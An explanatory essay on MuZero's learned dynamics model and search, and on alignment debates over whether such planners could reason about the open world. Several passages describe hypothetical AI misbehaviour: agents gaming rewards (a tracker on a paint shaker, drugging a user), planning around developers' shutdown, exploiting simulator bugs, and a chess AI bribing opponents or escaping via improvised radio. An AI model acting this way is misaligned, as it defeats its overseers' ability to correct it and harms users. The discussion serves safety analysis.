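# MuZero's learned planning model and the step from game search to planning about the open world

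## What game search is given and what planning about the world would need

MuZero is a game-playing program that the London AI laboratory DeepMind published in 2019. It plays Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and 57 Atari video games, and it chooses its moves by looking ahead through possible continuations and comparing where they lead. Chess computers have done this for decades, using rules their programmers wrote into them. MuZero looks ahead without being given the rules, using a neural network that has learned from experience of the game to predict what matters for choosing a move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) reported in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that it matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that was given the rules.

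The result also bears on a debate in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some writers there expect capable AI systems to choose actions by using a model of the world to predict where those actions lead. Game programs already choose moves in roughly this way, but only within games. If hand-written rules were what limited them to games, a program that learns its own rules would be a large step towards a planner that can reason about anything. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls MuZero one of the most important bridges between planning and learning from experience. How close MuZero comes to such a planner depends partly on what designers give a game program besides the rules.

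### The vocabulary, with chess as the example

MuZero uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard terms in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step, the agent receives a state and selects an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward.

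In chess an action is a move, and the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. The state must include where the pieces are, whether each player may still castle, how often the position has already occurred and how many moves have passed without progress, because all of these affect what can happen next. AlphaZero's input has separate entries for the last three. A state that includes everything from the past that affects the future has what Sutton and Barto call the Markov property.

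The environment's dynamics are a single function, p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability of arriving in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. A model is anything that predicts this function's output, such as rules written as code or a trained network.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of future rewards,

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

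where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there under its policy. In chess, with γ set to 1, the return is simply the result of the game, so a value of 0.9 means a nearly won position and 0 an even one.

A network can play with a policy alone, taking in a position and outputting a move. Tree search adds lookahead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the version used in AlphaZero, Monte Carlo tree search, which ran 800 simulations for each move during training. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a path through the tree of possible moves. At every position, it favours moves that have rarely been tried, that the network initially rates as likely (the policy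 prior), and that have led to good positions so far. When it reaches a position new to the tree, the network estimates that position's value, and the estimate is added to the running average of every move along the path. If a capture that looks good at first leads to bad positions three moves later, its average falls and the remaining simulations go to other moves. When the search ends, the program favours the move it visited most.

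### Chess programs as consequentialists

The alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning "consequentialist" in *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on the online reference work Arbital. The article defines consequentialist reasoning as choosing an action because one forecasts that it will lead to a preferred outcome. "Consequentialist planning" means the same thing, and neither term implies a commitment to the moral theory of consequentialism.

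The definition requires a forecast of what follows from each option, a ranking of the forecast outcomes, and a rule that outputs the option with the best forecast. Forecasts are usually uncertain, so the ranking has to be numerical to allow a gamble to be compared with a safe result. Tree search in chess meets these requirements because the rules of the game provide the forecasts, the value estimates provide the numbers, and the final choice of move applies the rule. Yudkowsky therefore counts a chess program that searches far ahead as a consequentialist over a narrow domain.

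Good play alone would not show that a system plans. Arbital uses the word "pseudoconsequentialist" for systems that behave as if they chose actions by their results but contain no explicit forecast. A program that learns the video game Pong may only repeat paddle movements that won before. Natural selection also shaped organisms around reproduction without any model of the future, which became visible when the environment changed and human genes did not adjust at once to birth control. Determining whether a system plans therefore requires looking at how it picks actions, and preferably at what it does when circumstances change.

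People can plan across different domains, which chess programs do not do. In Yudkowsky's example, a person chooses a chess move to win a game, wins the game to win a tournament, wins the tournament for the prize money, uses the money to rent a car, and drives the car to the supermarket for milk. He calls this cross-domain consequentialism and regards it as a critical part of human intelligence. When such planning relies on a model of the world at large, it can be called "world-model consequentialism".

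In the standard formalism, searching a chess program's tree more deeply would find more checkmates but would never reach an event outside the game, such as buying milk. A game is an episodic task, which means it finishes in a terminal state. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a terminal state as one that leads only to itself, with zero reward, so there is nothing further to forecast after checkmate.

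### Logical chess and real-world chess

In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky distinguishes real-world chess from "logical" chess. In real-world chess, a player can bribe or drug the opponent, or rearrange the board while the opponent looks away. Logical chess is a thought experiment in which the universe consists only of the board and two players who stand outside its physics, and the rules of chess are unalterable laws of nature.

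He uses the contrast to define a rich domain. A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, if its space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best ones, and if its known mechanics do not let them prove that some event or goal is out of reach. Logical chess arguably meets the first condition, since no human can search it exhaustively. It fails the second because people can prove from its rules that even a superhuman player cannot move a bishop to a square of the other colour or bribe an opponent. On this definition, even noughts and crosses played by physical people at a physical table is a richer domain than the bare rules of Go.

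Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* extends the list of things one can do in a real game of chess. Some are mundane, such as annoying the opponent or choosing a move that exploits their psychological weaknesses. A more extravagant option is to force badly designed circuits to act as a radio, reach a nearby wireless network, and continue from there. The page argues by example, and its author left it unfinished. Because it takes the standpoint of a cautious designer facing something much cleverer than any human, it supports a claim about which strategies might exist, but it gives no reason to think that a particular program would find them.

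The chess that DeepMind used to train AlphaZero was effectively a purely logical game. The opponent was the same network, the board was an array of numbers, and no event outside the simulation affected the result. In a closed environment like this, the actions, observations, reward and resets are fixed, and the dynamics depend on nothing outside the environment. In the open world, actions can have effects that no designer listed, including effects on the agent itself and on the machinery that computes its reward.

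### The argument from learned rules

With these terms the case for MuZero as the missing link can be put as a short argument.

1. Search in a game is consequentialist planning.
2. What confines this planning to the game is that its designers supply the rules.
3. MuZero plans as well as its predecessor and learns the rules for itself.
4. So the confinement is gone, at least in principle, and the same method could plan about the world.

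The first premise follows from Arbital's definition, and the third is close to what DeepMind reported for board games. The argument depends mostly on the second, which Schrittwieser and colleagues nearly state in their introduction. They write that earlier planning algorithms all relied on given dynamics, such as rules or an accurate simulator, and that this prevented their "direct application to real-world domains like robotics, industrial control, or intelligent assistants". They are more cautious about the conclusion, writing that their method is "potentially paving the way" towards real-world domains that lack a perfect simulator. Alignment writers have drawn stronger conclusions in both directions.

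### Seven supplied conditions

Rules are only part of what a game environment hands to a planner. It supplies seven conditions, and MuZero does without some of them.

| Condition | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transition rules | Perfect simulator | Learned model |
| 2. Legal actions within the search | Exact list at every position | Exact list for the current position only |
| 3. Recognition of endings within the search | Exact, with the final score | Learned value estimates |
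| 4. The set of actions the agent has at all | Fixed; 4,672 encoded moves in chess | Fixed; 18 actions in Atari |
| 5. What the agent observes | Board, with the last 8 positions | Board, or the last 32 Atari frames with the actions taken |
| 6. The reward signal | Win, draw or loss | The same, or points in Atari |
| 7. Resets and nearly unlimited practice | 44 million games of chess | 20 billion frames for an Atari game |

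*Transition rules* make the forecasts possible. The rules of chess are exact, so a simulated position twenty moves ahead is as reliable as one a single move ahead. Nobody can write an exact simulator of the world, so a planner has to learn its model from data. Learned models make mistakes, which can compound as each prediction builds on the last.

A list of *legal actions* keeps the search from considering impossible moves. AlphaZero sets the probability of illegal moves to zero everywhere in the tree. MuZero does so only for the current board position, where it can query the environment. Deeper in the tree it needs no list because, as Schrittwieser and colleagues explain, the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games. In chess, those are the moves the rules forbid. In the open world, an action may be missing from the data only because nobody has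 tried it, and a planner that avoids untried actions could miss the most important option.

*Endings* give the search a place to stop and a result. Few tasks in the world have a clear last step, and the milk example depends on consequences that come after the task is done. MuZero's search no longer receives a signal when a game ends, and it can continue past checkmate. But MuZero still learns about endings from games that have them. Its training treats a finished game as a state in which nothing more happens, and the network is meant to keep predicting the same value from then on.

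The *set of actions* limits what any search can consider. AlphaZero's chess network has one output for each combination of 64 starting squares and 73 kinds of move, so its search can consider only chess moves. The size of the set probably matters less than what the actions can affect. A computer keyboard has about a hundred keys, and a person can use it to move money or hire a stranger. The level of description also matters. Sutton and Barto note that an action can be the voltage on a robot's motor or the decision to go to graduate school. A human designer usually chooses the level before training begins, but planning about the world would require moving between levels.

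An agent can notice only the consequences that appear in its observations. In chess, both players see the entire position, so none of the state is hidden. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the general situation as a small agent in a big external world, where most of the state is hidden and the same camera image of a door could come from many places. The agent then needs a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. Computing the belief state and the best policy exactly is intractable, even when the model is known. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* notes in a footnote that MuZero does not directly address games of imperfect information such as poker.

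The *reward signal* defines what counts as a better outcome. Chess has an exact criterion, but even there a careless substitute does damage. Sutton and Barto warn that a program rewarded for taking pieces might take them even if doing so loses the game. Most real-world aims have no scoring rule as good as checkmate. The textbook convention also places the computation of reward outside the agent, beyond its power to change arbitrarily, because the reward defines the task. This holds in a closed environment such as chess, where no sequence of moves rewrites the scoring code. In the open world, some machine or person produces the reward, and the agent's actions may affect that machine or person. A planner with an accurate model of the world would therefore have those actions among the options it searches.

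How rewards are discounted also determines how far ahead outcomes count. In Atari, MuZero used a discount factor (γ) of 0.997, which corresponds to a horizon of about 330 steps by the usual rule of thumb, 1/(1 − γ).

*Resets and practice* make learning by trial and error practical in games. Each game starts afresh, however badly the last one went. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or more than 1,300 games a second. MuZero used 20 billion frames for an Atari game, which is over ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A version designed to need less data used 200 million frames, or about 39 days. Practice in the real world happens in real time, and some mistakes there cannot be undone.

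### What the second premise requires

Schrittwieser and colleagues list three places where AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game: transitions, available actions and endings. These are the first three conditions. MuZero "learns the rules" in the sense that it replaces all three with a learned network, though it still uses the rules to check which moves are legal in the current position. Conditions 4 to 7 are unchanged, so the second premise holds only if the first three account for most of what confines the search to games.

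In chess, a program that learns the rules is as confined to the board as one that is given them. Even if MuZero's network learned chess without error, it would have an exact model of only the formal game, because that game generated its data. Its observations would not include the opponent's greed, its actions would not include offering a bribe, and its model would end with the game, before any prize money was paid.

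A defender of the argument can answer that conditions 4 to 7 belong to the environment, not the method. The framework of states, actions and rewards is deliberately abstract, so the same algorithm could be connected to a robot or a web browser. This seems right, and it shows that the premise combines two claims. The first is that tree search cannot start in a domain for which nobody can write a simulator. That is plausible, and it is all that DeepMind claims in its introduction. A learned model does remove this obstacle. The second is that search with a learned model, once connected to a wider environment, would follow the consequences of actions however far they extend. This requires the model to stay accurate about actions and effects that were rare or absent in its training, which practice in a closed environment does not test.

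## How MuZero learns a model and searches inside it

MuZero uses the same tree search as AlphaZero, but runs it on the predictions of a learned model instead of the rules of the game.

### Where AlphaZero's search needs the rules

AlphaZero pairs a neural network with a simulator that implements the rules. The network takes a position s and returns a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the result, v. The simulator, not the network, determines the next position, the legal moves and when the game ends. The search stops at a finished game and uses the true result instead of v, so a checkmate in AlphaZero's search tree is always a real checkmate, however poor the network is.

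The program also used the rules outside the tree. According to Silver and colleagues, the rules shaped the layout of the network's inputs and outputs, and the typical number of legal moves in each game set the amount of random noise added to make the program explore. The rules also determined the score of every finished game, and chess games that ran too long counted as draws. MuZero stops using the rules inside the tree but still uses them in most of these other ways.

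### Three functions in place of a simulator

Where AlphaZero has a simulator, MuZero has a learned dynamics model, a trained network that predicts what follows from an action. Schrittwieser and colleagues divide the system into three functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The subscript t counts real steps and the superscript k counts simulated ones. The representation function h turns the observations so far into a latent state s⁰, an array of numbers. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function f returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does, but its input is a latent state instead of a board.

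To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies h once and g three times, and uses f to evaluate each latent state. The lookahead uses no observations after the first, so nothing corrects the errors g makes.

The latent state can be much smaller or much larger than the observation. In Atari, the 32 frames and their actions come to nearly 1.2 million numbers, which the function h reduces to 256 grids of 6 × 6, or 9,216 numbers. In Go, the latent state also has 256 grids, but each is the size of the board, so an input of about 6,100 numbers becomes 92,416. A reader of *MuZero Intuition* (2020), a plain-language account by MuZero's lead author, Schrittwieser, assumed that the latent state must be smaller than the board because the model compresses it. Schrittwieser replied that the latent state has 256 grids. It therefore has more than enough room for a complete copy of the Go position, but whether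 it holds one depends on training.

### One simulation, with numbers

Each simulation has three stages, called selection, expansion and backup. In the selection stage, the search starts from s⁰ and at every state follows the action with the highest score,

Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) · c.

Q(s, a) is the average return of the simulations that have taken action a from state s so far. P(s, a) is the policy prior. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried action a from state s, and N(s) is the total over all actions at that state. The first term reflects the results of earlier simulations. The second combines the prior with a preference for rarely tried actions, and it shrinks as an action is tried more often.

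The factor c is 1.25 + log((N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652). The logarithm adds less than 0.001 after four visits and about 0.04 after 800, so c stays close to 1.25 in practice. *MuZero Intuition* simplifies the formula by dropping the logarithm.

The search expands the tree when its path reaches an action whose result it has not yet computed. The function g computes the reward and the new latent state, f computes the policy and value for that state, and the search adds the state to the tree. Each simulation calls each function at most once, because the tree stores everything computed earlier. The amount of computation is therefore of the same order as AlphaZero's.

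In the backup stage, the search works back along the path. For each action on it, it computes the return G from that action onwards, which is the sum of the predicted rewards and the value estimate at the end, with the usual discounting. It then updates the average and adds one to the visit count:

Q ← (N · Q + G) / (N + 1).

MuZero rescales Q using the lowest and highest values seen so far in the current search tree, so that the same formula works across games. The prior lies between 0 and 1, whereas Atari scores can reach 21 in Pong and more than a million in Atlantis. MuZero's designers could have entered each game's maximum score by hand, but they wanted to avoid relying on that knowledge.

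For example, in a single-agent task where those lowest and highest values are 0 and 1, rescaling changes nothing. The search has visited the current state four times, and √4 = 2.

| Action | Q | Prior | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.5 + 0.7 × 2/4 × 1.25 ≈ 0.94 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 + 0.3 × 2/2 × 1.25 ≈ 0.98 |

The search tries B, although the network initially favored A. Suppose the model returns 0.2 this time because the next state on this path looks bad. The average for B falls to (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4. After five visits in total, A scores about 0.99 and B about 0.68, so the next simulation goes to A.

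This calculation meets the earlier definition of consequentialist planning, because the program turned away from B after forecasting a worse outcome from it. In AlphaZero, the position evaluated at 0.2 would be one that the rules allow, and only the evaluation could be wrong. In MuZero, the network predicts both the situation and its value, and the search would still turn away from B even if the true return were 0.9.

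The same formula explains how MuZero can search without a list of legal moves below the root of the tree (the current position). ipsec's *Pseudocode for MuZero Unplugged*, which outlines a later variant that can learn from recorded games alone, gives the search the legal actions at the root and the complete list of actions everywhere else. The search treats an untried action as having a value of zero. If the action's prior is 0.001, its score after 800 simulations is only about 0.04, so the search ignores it unless every alternative looks almost worthless. This keeps out illegal moves, but also unusual legal moves with the same prior.

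To counter this during training, MuZero mixes random noise into the prior at the root, with a weight of 25% in ipsec's code, so that the search sometimes examines a legal action that the network rates poorly. It adds no such noise deeper in the tree.

### How search results become training targets

After each search, MuZero picks a real action, usually at random in proportion to the number of visits each action received. The environment returns an observation and a reward. The program stores these along with the visit counts and the value the search estimated for the current state. In board games, it keeps the most recent million games.

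To train, it picks a position from a stored game and applies h to the observations up to that point. It then feeds g the next five actions that were really taken, one at a time. This "unrolling" gives predictions for the starting position and for each of the five steps after it. The loss, a number that training tries to make small, adds up the errors:

l = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + λ‖θ‖², with K = 5.

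The three terms in the brackets compare the predicted reward, value and policy with their targets. The last term discourages large network weights, θ.

The reward target u is the reward the environment gave at that step. The policy target π is each action's share of the search's visits. If the search in the example had stopped after the second visit to B, A would have three visits and B two. The targets would then be 0.6 and 0.4, compared with priors of 0.7 and 0.3, and training would move the network's prior slightly towards B. Real searches are longer. MuZero runs 50 simulations per decision in Atari and, like AlphaZero, 800 in board games.

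The value target z is the final result in board games. Atari games can last half an hour, so there MuZero looks only ten steps ahead and relies on a search estimate, ν, for the rest:

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀.

All three functions learn together. If the value predicted for the fifth step is wrong, the correction passes back through every application of g and into h. Go, chess and shogi have no rewards before the end of the game, so DeepMind left out the reward term for them. MuZero's chess model therefore learned only from who won and which moves the search favored, and it never had to predict where a piece would stand.

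Another reader of *MuZero Intuition* asked about the policy term, since the network seems to generate both the prediction and the target. Schrittwieser agreed that the network is involved in both, but said that the search combines many value estimates into a better policy than the network's first guess, and the network can then train towards that policy. The other two terms keep the training from being circular by bringing in real rewards and results.

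These can correct the model only about actions the program has taken. If g wrongly predicts disaster after some action, the search will rarely choose it, so the program collects little data that could reveal the mistake. The noise at the root and the random choice of moves reduce this problem where bad moves do little harm.

A variant called MuZero Reanalyze gets more use out of each game by searching old positions again with the latest network. In the 2019 version, these fresh searches supplied the policy target for 80% of training updates. The recorded actions and rewards stay the same. *MuZero Intuition* explains that changing them would require resetting the environment to an arbitrary state, which isn't possible in the real world. A new search can therefore improve the estimate of the best action in a past position, but it provides no new evidence of what would have happened if that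 action had been taken. In ipsec's pseudocode, for example, the new search chooses an action, but the program discards it and replays the recorded one.

### What the latent state can leave out

The loss has no term for the observations, so a latent state need not match the true state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct the board or the screen. After three imagined steps, g produces a latent state s³, and after three real steps, h computes a latent state from what the program has observed. The original loss does not compare the two, so they can differ as long as both lead to good predictions of reward, value and policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

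They allowed this freedom to avoid two problems with many earlier programs, whose learned models tried to predict the next screen pixel by pixel, or at least to keep enough information to redraw it. Planning with whole screens takes too much computation in large problems, and a model that must be able to redraw the screen uses most of its capacity on details that may not affect the score. When Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) announced the journal version of the work in *MuZero*, they compared this with the weather, where knowing that an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of the raindrops.

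The reward determines which details MuZero's model can ignore. Suppose someone trains MuZero to win at chess and then wants it to finish games with as many pawns as possible. In a lost position, the number of pawns doesn't affect the result, so the latent state may not track it. If the model predicted whole boards, one could count the pawns in its predictions.

World models in a more general sense are meant to let a designer change the goal without retraining the dynamics. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes a generic version that learns how the environment behaves separately from any particular task and has a decoder that reconstructs observations from latent states. MuZero instead learns its dynamics and goal together. Researchers call a model like this value-equivalent, meaning that from the same starting state, the total reward along a path through the model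 matches the total along that path in the real environment.

"Learning the rules" is a misleading, or at least loose, description of what MuZero does. Someone who knows the rules of chess can answer questions about pawns, illegal moves and positions that no sensible player would reach. The training loss requires only that MuZero predict how the moves it tends to play affect the result. MuZero may have learned more than this, because its latent state in Go is large enough to allow it, and accurate predictions about a complicated game may be hard to make without representing much of the board.

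### Chance and hidden information

The original g is deterministic, so the same latent state and action always lead to the same next state. This suits board games such as chess, whose rules involve no dice. The opponent's reply is uncertain, but the search treats it as another action in the tree.

A deterministic g works less well when the same action can lead to different outcomes. Suppose walking down a corridor is equally likely to lead to a locked door or an open one. The agent should fetch a key in the first case and walk through in the second, but g has to represent both cases with a single latent state. The value predicted from that state may be right on average, but the search cannot plan separately for each door.

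DeepMind later built a version that can handle chance events. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero*, which the GitHub user Mononofu (2022) posted with DeepMind's copyright notice, splits each imagined step in two. One function predicts the situation after the action but before the chance event. The network then gives a probability for each possible chance outcome, the search draws one, and a second function computes the next latent state. In the puzzle game 2048, the first half of a step would be the sliding of the tiles and the second the appearance of a new one. The program learns what the chance outcomes stand for, but its designers set their number to 32 in all experiments.

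Hidden information is harder to handle. Because h takes past observations as well as the present one, MuZero can in principle retain information about a card revealed earlier. But it still has to act on a single latent state, without an explicit belief state. The original method does not cover poker. Mononofu's code includes settings for Leduc poker, a very small version of the game. They require an additional network that represents an average policy and shares the choice of actions with the search. Planning about other people looks more like poker than chess, because other people usually know things the planner does not.

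### The seven conditions, inside and outside the tree

DeepMind's announcement claimed that MuZero masters its games "without needing to be told the rules". That is nearly true of the search, but in real play MuZero is still told when a game has ended and who won, as lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College point out. Here is how each of the seven supplied conditions applies to MuZero.

| Condition | Inside the search | At each real step |
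|---|---|---|
| 1. Transition rules | Learned, apart from whose turn it is | The environment carries out the action |
| 2. Legal actions | No list; the learned prior steers away from illegal moves | Exact list, used at the root |
| 3. Endings | No signal; learned values carry on past the end | The environment ends the game, or a move limit does |
| 4. The set of actions | Fixed by the designers | The same |
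| 5. Observations | None after the start | Chosen by the designers |
| 6. Reward | Predicted in Atari; only the result matters in board games | Issued by the environment |
| 7. Resets and practice | Each simulation restarts from s⁰ | A fresh game after every ending |

The exception in the first row concerns two-player games. A position that is good for one side is bad for the other, so the backup has to reverse the sign of the value at every other move. MuZero does not learn to do this; ipsec's pseudocode reverses the sign according to a function that returns whose turn it is, and Mononofu's version works out the turn from the starting player and the moves so far. The programmers therefore supplied the facts that there is an opponent, that the two sides alternate, and that their interests are exactly opposed. These facts are trivial for chess, but in a negotiation or a market, working out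 who will act next and what they want would be a large part of the problem.

Conditions 4 and 5 also reflect knowledge of particular games. In chess, MuZero's designers gave it the last 100 positions, instead of the eight AlphaZero received, so that it could predict draws correctly. A game is drawn after fifty moves by each side without progress, and no program can anticipate that from a short history unless it has a counter. Someone who knew the rules had to notice this. The *'MuZero' directory*, an online bibliography, lists a 2021 extension to "complex action spaces" by Hubert and colleagues, so the program need not choose from a short list of actions like Atari's 18, but a designer still defines the action space.

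Condition 6 can cause confusion because g has a reward output. The target for that output is the number that the environment issued, so g learns to predict a score that somebody else defined, and MuZero does not work out for itself what is worth pursuing. When the prediction and the score disagree, training changes the prediction. Play cannot alter the scoring code, so MuZero's training includes no examples of actions that alter it.

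The learned model brings a real gain on the last condition. AlphaZero's search returns repeatedly to the current position to try different continuations, which it can do because a simulator is easy to rewind, unlike a factory or a conversation. MuZero tries continuations inside its model and then acts once in the environment, so it can choose an action without rewinding anything. It still has to start the environment afresh for each new game it learns from. In ipsec's settings for Atari, 350 copies of the program play at the same time, and each new game begins with a new copy of the environment.

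## Arguments over whether a learned model makes a planner open-ended

The dispute is over MuZero's possible successors, since hardly anyone claims that MuZero itself could plan about the open world. If engineers kept the learned model, the value estimates and the search, but trained the model on far more than a game, the result might plan about anything the model covers. People readily link having a learned model to this broader kind of planning. In the forum thread *Misc. questions about EfficientZero*, one respondent called EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that learns Atari games from much less play, more "consequentialist" because it has a model, but regarded this as a matter of degree.

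### A MuZero-like planner with a model of the world

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the breadth of human intelligence, to have the same main parts as MuZero. *My AGI Threat Model* (Byrnes, 2021) describes three parts that learn: a world model that predicts what would happen, a value function that judges whether it would be good, and a planner that uses both to look for plans. A fourth part, the "reward function calculator", is human-written code whose output trains the value function. Byrnes thinks this design is likely because it extends existing systems such as MuZero, and because he believes the human brain works in much the same way, which gives researchers a second route to it.

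In both designs, the value function takes the model's latent variables as its input. Byrnes infers that a system can only want things that its model represents as concepts. A person can like football because they have a concept of it, but nobody can plan to bring about a sensory pattern they have never conceived of. By the same reasoning, a chess program with no concept of prize money cannot prefer moves because they earn it.

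Byrnes's system avoids this limit because its model keeps growing as it learns after deployment. It can pick up an idea in a conversation and apply it from then on. It also sets its own subgoals. If it values a better microscope and infers that a smaller laser would make one possible, it comes to value the smaller laser too. MuZero's network stops changing when training ends, and its search proceeds one move at a time.

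The case for open-ended planning depends mostly on these additions. Byrnes assumes a model that can come to represent any part of the world, including the system itself, and asks what a planner would do with it. MuZero is evidence that the parts work together, but it gives little reason to expect the model to grow this way. One reader of the post objected that research was heading instead towards huge training runs on fixed data, after which a system could pick up new ideas without changing its weights.

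Large language models have developed largely along those lines. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, still expects a different kind of AI to replace them, with a safety profile closer to MuZero's than to theirs. He bases this on where each kind gets its abilities. He thinks a language model produces a step in a clever plan almost entirely because people have written similar things in similar situations. He illustrates this with made-up probabilities of finding a difficult mathematical proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after the model has learned to predict text, and 30% after reinforcement learning. On a logarithmic scale, text prediction accounts for about 95% of that improvement. In the systems he expects, a step appears because the system predicts that a plan containing it will succeed. The step need not resemble anything a person has done, which is also true of MuZero's moves.

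A system would support Byrnes's forecast if it built its model mainly from its own experience, used something it had learned in one domain to reach a goal in another, and could no longer do so when researchers switched off its search. The forecast would lose support if systems that learn their models mainly from experience kept needing a new model for each task, no matter how varied their training became.

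### Reward from the real world

David Silver, one of AlphaZero's creators, and Richard Sutton want to move this kind of learning out of simulators. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from experience instead of human data. In their account, as summarised in TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, an era of simulation produced the Go program AlphaGo, an era of human data began with the language model GPT-3, and the era of experience began in 2024 with DeepMind's AlphaProof. AlphaProof learned to prove theorems by interacting with a formal proof checker, which makes it an odd first example of learning from the world, because a proof checker is a closed environment with exact rules.

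The proposal goes much further than AlphaProof and would replace several of the conditions that games provide. Agents could act and observe through interfaces made for people, according to VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*. Their reward would come from measurable quantities such as profit, exam results or energy consumption. Silver and Sutton suggest that even one such signal might produce broad intelligence, because a simple goal in a complex environment can require many skills. To make an agent follow its user's wishes, they would have a neural network select and combine the signals. If the user wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps, and the formula would change over time according to how satisfied the user is.

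Practice is harder to replace. A fitness agent that learned from one sleep measurement per user per night would need a million users for 200 nights to match the 200 million frames that even the low-data version of MuZero used for each Atari game. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that Silver and Sutton see the slow pace of processes such as medical studies as a natural brake on reckless progress. That pace would also slow the learning they hope for.

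In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) accepts Silver and Sutton's forecast about capabilities but not their plan for control. He points out that an agent rewarded for the steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for sleep could drug the user. Developers now deal with such failures by switching the agent off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work until agents become good enough at planning about the real world to treat the developers as part of it. An agent could then foresee that the developers will switch it off and plan around that, as it would around any other obstacle. MuZero cannot do this in chess because no chess position represents its developers' decisions. Byrnes adds that he, Silver and Sutton all have in mind future systems in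 which reinforcement learning is far more central than in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025.

All three writers accept that this training would produce broadly capable planners, so their disagreement does not test that claim. Researchers could test it by training an agent on a single measured signal and then giving it an unrelated goal. If the agent reused its skills and its model to pursue the new goal, Silver and Sutton's argument for breadth would look much stronger. If agents improved only where feedback was quick and easy to get, reinforcement learning would have spread to more closed environments without reaching the open world.

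### How much room training leaves

Leong (2024) asked on LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment debate takes place, *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?* One participant replied that the label "reinforcement learning" matters less than how much room training leaves for unintended solutions. If a simulated two-legged robot is rewarded only for climbing a mountain 15 km away, any method will earn the reward, including exploiting a bug in the physics simulator that flings the robot across the map. If the reward instead depends on the exact placement of each foot, the robot will probably walk much as its designers intended.

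Distant rewards are also very hard to learn from, because a robot that moves at random never reaches the mountain. The participant concluded that reinforcement learning works in practice only when something guides it, and that this guidance narrows what it can find. The structure of the game and the way MuZero models it guide MuZero's training. That training can discover chess strategies no human knows, but it will not produce a general superintelligence with strong preferences about paperclips.

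Byrnes replied that this reassurance would not apply to a system that could learn an open-ended model of any aspect of the world and of itself. The other participant thought it would still apply to some extent, since whatever made such a system trainable would also guide it. Byrnes answered that a training method can have enough structure to work and still leave room for results its designers don't expect. For example, nobody could work out MuZero's chess strategies from its source code, or predict nuclear weapons from the architecture of the human brain.

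The other participant did not dispute these examples, and agreed that improved versions of MuZero would be more concerning and more likely to do surprising things in more general environments. But they still distinguished between knowing which strategies a system will use and knowing the scope of its search. For example, a chess player may be unable to predict MuZero's next move but can be sure that it will be a legal chess move.

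This makes the environment more important than the learned model. Researchers could test how far this generalises by training the same program in increasingly complicated simulators, each time listing beforehand the kinds of strategy the simulator allows. Strategies that stayed within those lists would support the view that structure keeps training within known bounds. If the program kept finding kinds of strategy nobody had listed, Byrnes's worry would apply well before anyone built a model of the whole world.

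### Grand challenges that narrow systems solved

In 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in writing how hard alignment would be. Ngo started from the history of AI's "grand challenges". He said people once considered chess the pinnacle of human reasoning, but the algorithm that solved it was essentially useless for real-world tasks. Go required more flexible learning, yet the systems that beat people at it were nowhere near generalising to anything else. Ngo said the same of StarCraft, Dota and protein folding. He expected the pattern to continue until after AI had surpassed people at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research.

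MuZero's method covers more games than AlphaZero's, but each planner it has produced so far is as narrow as AlphaZero's. Each game needs its own training run, and a network trained on Go cannot play chess.

Ngo did not expect the pattern to last for ever. He thought that a system that memorises more and more patterns from the real world has to understand them at a higher level, and so gradually develops a world model. He assigned most of his probability of catastrophe to AGI trained mainly by open-ended reinforcement learning. He thought such AGI was a long way off, because long-term feedback from the real world is slow and sufficiently rich artificial environments would be hard to create.

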